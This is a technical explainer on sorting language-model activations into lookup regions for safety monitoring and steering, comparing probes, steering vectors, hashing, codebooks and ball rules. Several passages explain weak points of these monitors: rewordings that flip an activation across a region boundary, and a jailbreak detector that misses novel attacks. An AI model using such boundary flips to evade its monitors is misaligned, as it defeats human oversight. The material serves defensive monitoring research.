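# Sorting model activations into lookup regions: classification, steering and failure at region boundaries

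## Activations, probes, steering and the idea of a lookup table

An activation lookup table is a tool for monitoring and controlling a neural network through its activations, the long vectors of numbers that every layer produces as a language model runs. The table's builder sorts these vectors into a finite set of regions ahead of time and records what each region seems to mean and what change, if any, to make to a vector that lands there. At run time, a program finds the vector's region, looks up its row and acts on it. Engineers usually read and change activations with simpler tools, the linear probe and the steering vector, so a table has to work better than these to be worth using.

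Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going into a model and the words coming out. A model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one of these lists, called a vector, for each token. A vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, and in large models d is in the thousands. Most work on language models uses the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation that passes from one layer to the next in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Later layers compute from this stream, so changing the vector at layer 20 affects the input to every layer from 21 onward.

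### Reading an activation with a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. This gives the score s = w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If s exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text. The weights come from training on examples that people have labelled.

*Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on software for running probes inside a live model, includes a small example that trains probes to detect toxic comments. It runs 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and keeps the residual-stream vector at the last token of each. For each of five layers, it trains a probe on 70% of the comments and tests it on the rest. This took about four minutes per layer on a laptop, and the probes reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85.

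AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0, according to *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course. The GPT-2 probe therefore ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one slightly more than 80% of the time.

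AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the monitor flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful examples that the monitor flags), so it is low whenever either is low. For example, precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.3 gives an F1 of 0.45. Google recommends watching the false-positive rate when false alarms are worse than misses. This is often true for a company whose users are mostly harmless.

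Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by weighing false alarms against misses, and gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. They consider cyberattacks a good test for a monitor because a request to attack a system looks a lot like a request to defend one. Their simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages these sums over the prompt. Their best probes are more elaborate and perform about as well as a separate language model used as a judge, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them. Still, probes are a fairly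 accurate baseline that needs little extra computation, and DeepMind has put probes of this kind into Gemini for real users.

### Changing an activation with a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the activation at one layer while the model runs. The model's weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the old behaviour. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count this reversibility as one of the main advantages of steering over retraining.

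The best-known way to build a steering vector needs only two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) recorded a model's activations at one layer for "Love" and for "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and multiplied the difference by a strength setting. It then added the result at that layer while the model continued other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the same vector cut a Llama 3 model's average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, but it also made the text less fluent, raising a measure of disfluency from 16.0 to 20.4.

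With more examples, the usual method is a difference of means. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes collecting activations from prompts that show the unwanted behaviour and from prompts that show the wanted behaviour, averaging each group, and subtracting the unwanted average from the wanted average to get v. The update is x ← x + αv, where α controls the strength.

Probes and steering vectors both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in activation space. If it does, a probe can measure the concept by how far an activation lies along that direction, and a steering vector can strengthen it by moving the activation further. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the weak form of the hypothesis (some concepts are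 directions) than for the strong form (all of them are).

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) recounts earlier tests in which steering vectors that worked on average had no effect on some inputs and pushed the model the wrong way on others. Braun looked for the reason using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the activations for the two kinds of answer separated cleanly along the steering direction. Where they did not, Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too crude an approximation of what the model has learned. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but it suggests trying to steer differently in different regions of activation space.

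### Dividing the space into regions

A lookup table stores a label and an edit for each region of activation space. To make one, the builder first runs a large amount of text through the model and collects the activations. A rule then divides the space into regions. The rule can be a grid, a hash function or, most often in recent work, a codebook, which is a list of reference vectors called codes. With a codebook, each activation belongs to the region of its nearest code. The builder looks at which texts produced the activations in each region, then labels the region and chooses an edit for it.

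*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a table of this kind with 800 codes. Each code is scored by how often it appeared in harmful responses, and only the harmful codes have an edit. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses real activations from the data as reference points, so each region comes with the text that produced its reference point. An earlier design by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) goes further and trains the model to run on its codes, with each layer passing on a sum of the closest codes instead of the original activation. Swapping in the codes for a topic such as football or dragons changed what the model wrote about.

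As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation has only two entries, so it is a point on a plane, and the table has four codes.

| Code | Position | Label | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | cookery | none |
| B | (5, 1) | household chemicals | add (0, −1) |
| C | (1, 5) | polite refusal | none |
| D | (5, 5) | making a poison | add (−3, 0) |

The codes are at the corners of a square, so the edges between regions are the vertical and horizontal lines through 3. B's edit pushes an activation down, away from D, and D's edit pushes it left, toward refusal.

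A prompt about cleaning products produces the activation (4.5, 2.8). This is 1.87 from B, 2.26 from D, 3.94 from A and 4.13 from C. B is nearest, so the program records "household chemicals" and adds (0, −1), which gives (4.5, 1.8). The model then continues with the new activation.

Now someone rewords the prompt slightly, and the activation comes out at (4.5, 3.1), 0.3 higher than before. D is now closer than B (1.96 away against 2.16), so the lookup returns D's record, "making a poison", and the edit moves the activation to (1.5, 3.1), in the refusal region. The edits increase the distance between the two activations elevenfold, from 0.3 to about 3.3. A boundary flip is a small change like this one that moves an activation into another region. The margin is the distance from an activation to the nearest edge of its region, which was 0.2 for the first prompt.

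A linear probe would also have flipped between the two prompts. A probe that scores only the second entry, with a threshold of 3, passes the first prompt and flags the second. But its scores, 2.8 and 3.1, show that both prompts are borderline. Kramár and colleagues use this information by sending a prompt to a full language model when the probe's score falls in a middle band. Doing so for about 8% of prompts brought the error rate below that of either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. The table in the example keeps only the letter B or D, a practice known as hard assignment, so it can't distinguish a borderline case from a clear one. A soft assignment would keep the distances that the program computed along the way.

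The jump in the edit is a different matter. A plain steering vector adds the same numbers to both activations, so they leave exactly as far apart as they came in. A table cannot promise that, because giving neighbouring regions different edits is the whole point of having one. (Someone who switches a steering vector on only when a probe crosses its threshold brings the jump back.)

### Two neighbouring ideas

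"Quantization" can mean dividing activation space into cells for lookup, but it also means rounding a model's numbers to save memory and time. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model up to four times smaller, as *QTALE* (2026) notes. *PLoQ* (Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues, 2026) rounds the activations themselves, to about 4.2 bits per number on average. This rounding also divides activation space into cells. At 4 bits per number, an activation of 1,000 numbers has 16 to the power of 1,000 possible rounded values. But nobody labels these cells or attaches edits to them, and the method succeeds when the model behaves as if no rounding had happened. The two kinds of quantization can use the same algorithms. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compresses weights with k-means, a clustering algorithm that also produces codebooks, but it uses the clusters only to store numbers compactly.

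The sparse autoencoder is more similar to a region table. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method. An autoencoder can describe an activation as a lot of chemistry plus a little politeness, while a region table with hard assignment places it in a single region. Rumbelow points out that even knowing that an activation lies near both A and B is different from knowing that it is made of A plus B.

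Sparse autoencoders offer a warning for anyone building a lookup table, since both methods start by dividing up activations without a particular question in mind. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says sparse autoencoders proved useful for forming hypotheses about a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, plain probes and steering vectors did better. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where steering with ordinary difference-of-means vectors scored 84.5 and steering through an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

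### What a table might gain and lose

One hope for lookup tables is that they will provide a record people can read. Garg and colleagues log the harmful code behind every edit and the benign code it pushed toward, so someone investigating a false alarm can look up which entry caused it, whereas a probe provides only a number. However, the log's usefulness depends on its labels, and a region containing unrelated texts will get a tidy but misleading name.

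Braun's results suggest that one steering vector may not suit every input, so it is plausible that 800 local vectors would work better. The local vectors still need to be compared with a single well-chosen vector, because each is based on fewer examples.

Tables should also be easy to extend. Covering a new topic requires only a new code and an entry in its row, with no retraining. Rumbelow's method adds codes automatically. An activation too far from every existing reference point becomes a new one, and the old ones don't move. The edges between regions do move, however. In the example, a fifth code at (4.5, 3) would take over parts of B's and D's regions, and both of the prompts above would get a new label and a new edit.

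However, a lookup table treats every activation in a region the same way, so it ignores any differences between them. Smaller regions would lose less detail, but each would contain fewer recorded examples, and some would contain none. If a user's prompt produced an activation in an empty region, the program would have no sound basis for a label or an edit. How much detail does a table of practical size lose, and how often does it have no useful entry for an activation?

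If many activations are close to a region boundary, as both prompts' activations were in the example, small rewordings will regularly change the label and the edit, and someone who can try many rewordings can search for one that does. Such changes will be rare if most activations are far from any boundary.

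## Four ways to assign an activation to a region

The rule that assigns activations to regions affects how much detail a table loses and how often it has no entry to return. Builders mostly use one of four rules: cutting each coordinate at fixed points, cutting the space with random planes, assigning each activation to the nearest code in a codebook, or drawing a ball of fixed radius around each stored activation.

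Coordinate cuts, random planes and codebooks divide the whole space, so every activation has a region. Balls leave gaps, and an activation in a gap has no entry. A builder can draw random planes before seeing any activations, but needs a large sample of activations to fit a codebook.

We can compare the four methods using the example from the previous section. Its codes are A (cookery) at (1, 1), B (household chemicals) at (5, 1), C (polite refusal) at (1, 5) and D (making a poison) at (5, 5). Two similar prompts produce the activations (4.5, 2.8) and (4.5, 3.1).

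### Thresholds and intervals on each coordinate

The simplest rule compares each entry of the activation with a threshold and writes 1 if the entry is higher and 0 if it isn't. The resulting bits form a binary word that names the region. With a threshold of 3 on both entries, (4.5, 2.8) becomes 10 and (4.5, 3.1) becomes 11. These words match the regions of B and D exactly, but only because the four codes are at the corners of a square.

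With several thresholds per coordinate, the regions become the cells of a grid. If every interval has width w, an entry's cell number is the entry divided by w, rounded down. With w = 1, the two prompts fall in cells (4, 2) and (4, 3).

Grids become impractical for activations with many entries, because dividing each of d coordinates into m intervals makes m to the power of d cells. Even two intervals per entry give a 4,096-entry activation 2 to the power of 4,096 cells, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Almost all of them would stay empty however much text the builder ran through the model. A practical grid therefore has to use few coordinates. With 20 coordinates, two intervals each give about a million cells, and three each give about 3.5 billion.

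Individual entries of the residual stream are also poor places to set thresholds. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, and there is little reason to expect those directions to line up with individual entries. A builder can instead learn useful directions first and apply thresholds to the activation's projections onto them.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) takes roughly this approach. Its small network multiplies an activation by a learned matrix, turns each result into a bit, and uses a second matrix to rebuild the activation from the bits. In one experiment, the network compresses 117,864 activations from a collection of books by storing, for each activation, only the positions of the bits that depart far enough from their average. To rebuild an activation, a program starts with the average word,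 flips the bits at the stored positions and applies the second matrix. This binary word is fitted to the data, unlike one made by applying fixed thresholds to the raw entries. A table keyed on the whole word would still have far too many rows, so a practical table would need to use only a few of the bits or accept near matches.

### Random hyperplanes

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) uses random functions that tend to give nearby vectors the same key. In the best-known version, SimHash, a program draws each entry of a random vector r, which has the same length as the activation x, from the standard normal distribution. It records 1 if r · x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The points where r · x equals zero form a hyperplane (the many-dimensional equivalent of a plane) through the origin, and the bit records which side the activation is on. Using k random vectors gives a k-bit key and up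 to 2^k regions, or 65,536 for 16 bits.

The chance that two activations x and y share a bit depends only on the angle θ between them. The part of r at right angles to the plane containing x, y and the origin adds nothing to r · x or r · y, so only r's projection onto that plane affects the bits. Because the entries of r are independent draws from the same normal distribution, this projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane.

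The bit for x is 1 when the shadow points within 90 degrees of x, which is a half-circle of directions. The bit for y is 1 over another half-circle, rotated by θ from the first. The bits differ when the shadow lands in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, which happens with probability 2θ/2π, or θ/π. The two activations therefore share a bit with probability 1 − θ/π. *HashEvict* (Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues, 2024) gives the equivalent result that the expected share of differing bits is θ/π, and adds that the observed share varies less with longer keys.

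Each bit uses a separate random draw, so all k bits agree with probability (1 − θ/π)^k. At 10 degrees, a single bit agrees with probability 0.944, but 16 bits all agree with probability about 0.40. To recover some of the lost matches, a builder can make several tables with independent hyperplanes and count two activations as neighbours if they match in any table. *Application of Structured State Space Models to High energy physics* (2025) describes this "OR" rule for hashing particle-detector data. If two activations match in one table with probability p, they match in at least one of five tables with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5.

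| Angle between activations | One bit agrees | All 16 bits agree | At least one of five tables matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.994 | 0.91 | above 0.9999 |
| 10° | 0.944 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.833 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| 60° | 0.667 | 0.0015 | 0.008 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |

Using five tables raises the chance of a match between activations 10 degrees apart from 0.40 to 0.92, while unrelated activations 60 degrees apart still match less than 1% of the time. This works well for a search engine, which can collect every candidate from the five tables and then measure the exact distances. It's less convenient for a table of edits, because the five tables can return five different rows for the same activation, and the builder has to decide whether to take a vote, average the edits or do something else.

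The probabilities also apply to the random choice of hyperplanes, not to later lookups. Once the hyperplanes are fixed, a given pair of activations either always shares a key or never does.

SimHash ignores the length of an activation, which can matter a great deal. In the example, A is at (1, 1) and D is at (5, 5), so they point in the same direction from the origin. Every hyperplane through the origin has both on the same side, so no number of bits will separate cookery from making a poison. Subtracting the average of the four codes, (3, 3), fixes this by moving A to (−2, −2) and D to (2, 2), which point in opposite directions and differ on every bit. But it also widens the angle between the two similar prompts from 2.7 to 11.4 degrees, which lowers the chance that they share a 16-bit key from 0.79 to 0.35.

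Another version of LSH takes length into account by slicing space into parallel slabs. It computes (a · x + b)/r and rounds down, where a is a list of random normal numbers, b is a random offset between 0 and r, and r is now the slab width. With a = (0.6, 0.8), b = 1 and r = 2, A falls in slab 1 and D in slab 4. Several of these functions together form a grid with random, slanted axes. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that projects a vector onto several random directions and their opposites, then chooses the region by which projection is largest.

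### What hashing has been used for

LSH has mostly been used for search and efficiency. *A Survey on Locality Sensitive Hashing Algorithms and their Applications* (2021) lists works on detecting earthquakes, finding songs from a hummed tune and searching a billion tweets. *Unnatural Language Processing* (2020) applies SimHash to sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise whole sentences), so a program looking for the closest stored sentence needs to check only a few nearby groups.

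Inside language models, hashing usually saves computation. A transformer's attention step compares each token with the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. The Reformer, one of several designs surveyed by Serret and colleagues, hashes the tokens' vectors and compares only those that land in the same or neighbouring groups. Two or four rounds of hashing gave fairly high accuracy compared with full attention, and eight rounds nearly matched it. Liu and colleagues use hashing to decide which tokens a Llama 3 model can drop from memory. At each step, their program drops the token whose hashed key differs in the most bits from the current token's. This shrank the memory by 30% to 70% with little loss of quality.

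In *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing*, Rabbani, Bornstein and Huang (2023) use hashes to pick which parts of a network to compute during training. They note that SLIDE, a similar earlier system, needs more than 50 hash tables.

These systems can tolerate a fair number of mistakes, since a missed match usually means that the model ignores one token or one neuron among many. In a table of edits, matching the wrong key can apply the wrong edit to the whole activation. The computation saved by hashing also matters less for such a table. Comparing a 4,096-entry activation with 800 codes takes about 3.3 million multiplications, against about 330,000 for five 16-bit hashes. But a model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, so even comparing the activation with every code adds less than 0.05%. Hashing would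 be more useful for a table with millions of stored activations.

Few papers use LSH keys on a language model's activations to classify or steer. The closest example is *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), which corrects facts in a language model without retraining it. *MEMOIR* adds an empty memory, an extra weight matrix, to one layer. For each correction, it averages the activations entering that layer over all the tokens of the prompt and subtracts an average taken from 100 unrelated prompts. It then marks the k largest entries with 1 and the rest with 0, and rearranges the marks by a fixed permutation. The correction changes only the columns of the memory marked 1.

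When a new prompt arrives, the program computes its marks and finds the stored correction whose marks are most similar. If the share of marks they have in common reaches a threshold, the program switches on that correction's columns. Otherwise, the original layer runs alone. Wang and colleagues found that corrected prompts, rewordings of them and unrelated prompts formed distinct peaks when plotted by this share, and they extended the method to 15,000 corrections.

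They describe the marking as a form of LSH because similar prompts get similar marks. But it uses no random hyperplanes, so the formula 1 − θ/π doesn't apply, and the evidence that it works comes from the measured overlaps. The program accepts any key close enough to a stored key, not just exact matches, so the method combines a hash with the ball rule described below.

*Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images* (2021) uses a similar hash to classify images. It shuffles an image network's feature vector in several fixed ways and, for each shuffle, records which of the first K entries is largest. It then counts the positions where two hashes differ and uses this distance to detect images unlike those the system already knows.

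### Codebooks found by clustering

A codebook puts its regions where the data are. The standard way to find a codebook is k-means, which starts with K codes. It assigns each activation in the sample to the nearest code, then moves each code to the average of the activations assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the codes stop moving.

Suppose the activations are the single numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the two codes start at 1 and 2. In the first round, the code at 1 gets only the activation 1, while the code at 2 gets 2, 9 and 10 and moves to their average, 7. The activation 2 is now closer to the code at 1, so the second round reassigns it to that code. The codes then move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that.

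After fitting, the codes stay fixed. The edge between two neighbouring regions is flat and lies halfway between their codes. Regions at the outside of the codebook extend infinitely, so the nearest-code rule assigns every activation to a region. In the four-code example, an activation at (100, 40) is closest to D, so the table would label it "making a poison" even though it's far from any activation the builder has seen.

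Ordinary k-means uses straight-line distance. Spherical k-means compares directions instead, on the theory that direction carries most of the meaning in language models. It would have the same difficulty with A and D that SimHash has, unless the builder restored the lengths or centred the data.

### Training a codebook inside a network

K-means takes the activations as they are, but in vector quantization, machine-learning researchers now usually train the codebook together with two small networks. In the procedure Lu (2026) describes in a textbook on generative models, an encoder turns the input into a vector z, and the program replaces z with the nearest code c. A decoder then tries to rebuild the input from c alone. Training reduces the squared error between the input and the rebuilt version, so the codes have to capture whatever matters most for rebuilding.

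Training a network requires gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. The nearest-code step blocks gradients from reaching the encoder, because a small change in z usually leaves the nearest code, and therefore the error, unchanged. If z crosses an edge between regions, the output switches abruptly from one code to another.

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at c directly to z, as if the nearest-code step weren't there. The program gives the decoder z + sg[c − z]. The "stop-gradient" function sg returns its input unchanged when the network computes its output, but is treated as a constant when the network computes gradients. The decoder therefore receives exactly c, while the gradient passes to z. This approximation should be better when z is close to c.

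Two more terms in the training objective keep them close:

- The codebook loss, ‖sg[z] − c‖², moves the code toward the encoder's output.
- The commitment loss, β‖z − sg[c]‖², moves the encoder's output toward the code.

Both loss terms measure the distance between the encoder's output and the chosen code, but the stop-gradient makes the first term update only the code and the second only the encoder. β controls how strongly the second term pulls the encoder's output toward the code. According to Lu, values of β from 0.1 to 2.0 worked about equally well in the method's original experiments.

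Many builders replace the codebook loss with a moving average, which tends to be faster and more stable. For each code, the program keeps a running count N of the vectors assigned to it and a running sum m of those vectors. With a decay of 0.99, a batch of n vectors with sum s changes N to 0.99N + 0.01n and m to 0.99m + 0.01s, and the code moves to the new m/N. Suppose a code sits at 3.0 with N = 10 and m = 30, and 20 vectors arrive with an average of 4.0. Then N becomes 10.1, m becomes 30.5, and the code moves to about 3.02. This is much like k-means, except that the codes move in small steps and the data shift as the encoder learns.

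The same arithmetic explains how codes fall out of use. If no vectors in a batch are closest to a code, n and s are both zero, so N and m shrink by the same factor and the code doesn't move. Meanwhile, the encoder learns to move its outputs toward the codes in use. A code that starts in an empty part of the space can therefore stay unused for the rest of training, and a table with 400 rows may use far fewer of them.

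### A codebook for a frozen language model

A year before TRACE, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained codebooks on the activations of four models with frozen weights. The models were the small text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa and the language models LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (3 billion). Their system, CLVQ-VAE, replaces an activation from one layer with a code and tries to predict the activation four layers later, such as layer 32 from layer 28 in LLaMA-2. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, and the hope is that one code can represent what the two layers share.

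The encoder mixes the activation x with a transformed copy of it. Its output is z = (1 − α)x + α · LN(Wx + b), where W and b are learned, LN rescales the result to a standard size, and training sets α between 0 and 0.5. The original activation therefore always has at least half the weight. Garg and colleagues set this limit because an encoder that could change x more used fewer of the codes.

The method tries to prevent dead codes in two ways. First, k-means chooses the starting positions, so the codes begin where there are activations. Second, during training, the program finds the five codes nearest to each activation and draws one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the squared distance and the "temperature" τ is 1. Codes that are close but never the nearest therefore still get some activations and keep moving. With only three codes in the draw, at squared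 distances of 1, 1.5 and 3, the program would pick them about 57%, 35% and 8% of the time.

Many codes were still underused. Garg and colleagues measure use with perplexity, the number of equally used codes that would give the same spread. A codebook of 400 codes, trained on RoBERTa's activations for movie reviews, had a perplexity of 139. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 codes raised the perplexity only to 185. Raising β from its usual 0.1 to 0.6 or more lowered the perplexity to below 82.

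A word's code can depend on its context. In a negative movie review, the word "entertainment" went to code 137, and 91% of the words assigned to that code came from negative reviews. In a positive review, the same word went to code 73, and 97% of that code's words came from positive reviews. These are some of the clearer codes. For RoBERTa on this dataset, an average of 69% of a code's words came from its main class, compared with 50% for random assignment.

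To test whether the codes mattered, Garg and colleagues found the word that most influenced each prediction, looked up its code and removed that code's direction from the vector representing the whole text. They then measured how much worse a probe did at classifying the text. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, the probe's accuracy fell by 93%, to about 6%. Guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%, so removing the direction must have reversed most of the probe's answers instead of just hiding the information. A simpler codebook trained on a single layer caused a fall of 92.8%, so the cross-layer design added little in this case.

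The effect was much smaller in LLaMA-2, where accuracy fell by 13% on movie reviews, 6% on toxic comments and 2% on news topics. Ordinary hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the closest ones, caused falls that were 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points larger on all three. CLVQ-VAE did better than clustering on Qwen2.5, although the two were practically tied on news. Over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five and clustering in three. Clustering is probably worth trying first when building a codebook for a large language model, since it needs no encoder or decoder.

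People found CLVQ-VAE's codes easier to interpret than clusters. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds of the words assigned to a code or cluster, without the review, and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. The test used only 19 sentences from one dataset.

CLVQ-VAE's decoder can use the encoder's original outputs as well as the codes. Garg and colleagues included those outputs so that the codes could focus on broad concepts. A good prediction of the later layer is therefore weak evidence that the code kept the important information. A lookup table that stores only the code number would lose everything the decoder got directly from the encoder's outputs.

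Trained codebooks can also help decide where to intervene. *REAL* (2025) trains one on each attention head's activations as part of choosing which heads to steer.

### Balls around stored activations

The ball rule stores a set of activations and a radius, which define a ball around each stored activation. A new activation gets a stored activation's entry if the distance between them is no more than the radius. If it falls inside several balls, the program can use the entry of the nearest stored activation. If it falls inside none, the program follows the builder's chosen default, such as leaving the activation unchanged.

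If each of the four codes has a ball of radius 2 around it, (4.5, 2.8) is only in B's ball and (4.5, 3.1) is only in D's, which matches the codebook. With a radius of 1.5, neither prompt has an entry. With a radius of 2.3, both prompts are in both B's and D's balls. The activation at (100, 40), which the codebook labelled "making a poison", has no entry at any of these radii.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses this rule to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It compares sentence embeddings from a separate model rather than the language model's own activations, but the geometry is the same. The system stores 13,811 unsafe English prompts, each as a vector of 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1. It flags a new prompt, in any language, if its cosine similarity to the closest stored prompt (the cosine of the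 angle between their vectors) reaches a threshold. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a ball of radius 0.63 around each stored vector.

Despite its name, this codebook doesn't divide up the whole space. It contains no safe prompts, so a prompt that matches no entry is treated as safe, and an attack unlike any of the stored ones gets through. A builder could instead send every unmatched prompt for review, but this would cause many more false alarms.

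GRACE, a method for correcting a model's answers, puts balls around the model's own activations. Leader clustering, the family that includes Rumbelow's exemplar method, also uses a radius. Adding a maximum distance to an ordinary codebook leaves the flat boundaries between codes in place, but activations far from every code are no longer assigned to one.

In many dimensions, balls can leave most of the space uncovered. The largest circle that fits inside a square covers 79% of it. The largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube covers 0.25%, and in 100 dimensions the share is about 2 in 10⁷⁰. Real activations don't spread evenly through the space, so a table can still cover many of them if its stored examples are in the right places. The builder has to measure how many by running new text through the model and counting the activations that match no entry.

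## Resolution against coverage: how many regions to use

The builder of a lookup table has to trade resolution against coverage when choosing how many regions to use. Resolution is how finely the regions divide the activation space. Coverage is the share of activations encountered in use that fall in a region with enough recorded examples to act on. Smaller regions keep more detail but tend to lower coverage because each holds fewer recorded examples.

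The number of examples a region needs depends on how much error the builder can accept. Suppose a region holds 10 recorded activations, all from harmless text. Even if a quarter of the text landing there were harmful, all 10 examples would be harmless about 6% of the time, so 10 examples can't rule out a serious problem. With 300 harmless examples and no harmful ones, the builder can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 1%. Both calculations assume independent examples. Tokens from one document tend to produce similar activations, so 300 activations from three documents are much weaker evidence than 300 from separate documents.

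### How quickly the examples run out

A grid that divides each of d coordinates into m intervals has m^d cells, so N recorded activations average N/m^d per cell. With a million activations and ten intervals per coordinate, the average is 1,000 per cell on three coordinates and one per cell on six. On ten coordinates, at least 99.99% of the cells are empty.

Coverage can collapse with a fairly small increase in the number of regions. The table below assumes that each of a million recorded activations is equally likely to fall in any region, and that a region needs at least 10 activations.

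| Regions | Average examples per region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 54% |
| 200,000 | 5 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 0.00001% |

Real activations clump together, so coverage declines more gradually. Crowded regions still have plenty of examples long after sparse ones have run out. Activations from unusual text therefore lose coverage first, though a safety monitor's table may be most useful for that text.

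### How much each extra region buys

A codebook wastes fewer regions on empty space than a grid does, but it still needs a large number of codes if the data vary in many directions. If K codes divide a volume V of activation space, each region has a volume of about V/K and, in d dimensions, a width of about (V/K)^(1/d). The squared distance from an activation to its code therefore falls roughly as K^(−2/d). Zador's theorem gives the exact form of this result, which applies to well-placed codes when K is large.

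TRACE uses a codebook of 800 codes. Halving the typical distance between an activation and its code would cut the squared error to a quarter, but in d dimensions this takes 2^d times as many codes. Starting from 800, a builder would need 3,200 codes in two dimensions, about 819,000 in 10 and about 839 million in 20.

The relevant d is the effective dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of entries in the activation. A string in a room occupies three-dimensional space, but one number is enough to locate a point along it. Activations with 4,096 entries may likewise stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and the codes need to fill only that surface. Once the regions are as small as the activations' spread around the surface, the remaining variation runs in many more directions, and adding codes helps less.

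The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many regions a table should have. Suppose a table with K regions, built from N examples in d dimensions, estimates a quantity that changes smoothly across the space, such as the chance that a text is harmful. Treating everything in a region alike causes a squared error that shrinks as K^(−2/d). Having only N/K examples per region causes another that grows as K/N. The total is smallest when K grows in proportion to N^(d/(d+2)), at which point it falls as N^(−2/(d+2)). Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times as much in 10 and 2,048 times as much in 20. Finding a few directions that matter will usually help more than adding regions.

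### On-off patterns in image networks

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured the trade-off on image classifiers. They wanted a warning whenever a network's decision had no precedent in its training data. Their networks use ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron is either on or off. After training, their program runs the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, it records which neurons are on in one layer near the output, and it stores these patterns separately for each class. If the network classifies a new image as a 7, the program looks for the image's pattern among those stored for 7 and warns if it isn't there.

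The program accepts a pattern as a match if it differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons (a Hamming distance of at most γ). With γ = 0, only an exact match counts. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern matches 41 patterns when γ = 1 and 821 when γ = 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising γ step by step on a set of labelled images until a warning is reasonably likely to mean a real mistake.

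They tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on German traffic signs, where they built it only for stop signs.

| Images | γ | Images that set off a warning | Warnings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
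| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network had a 40-neuron layer with about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. MNIST's 60,000 training images could fill at most one in 18 million of these, yet 92% of new images exactly matched a stored pattern. The network evidently uses a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so a table can cover new inputs far better than its number of cells suggests.

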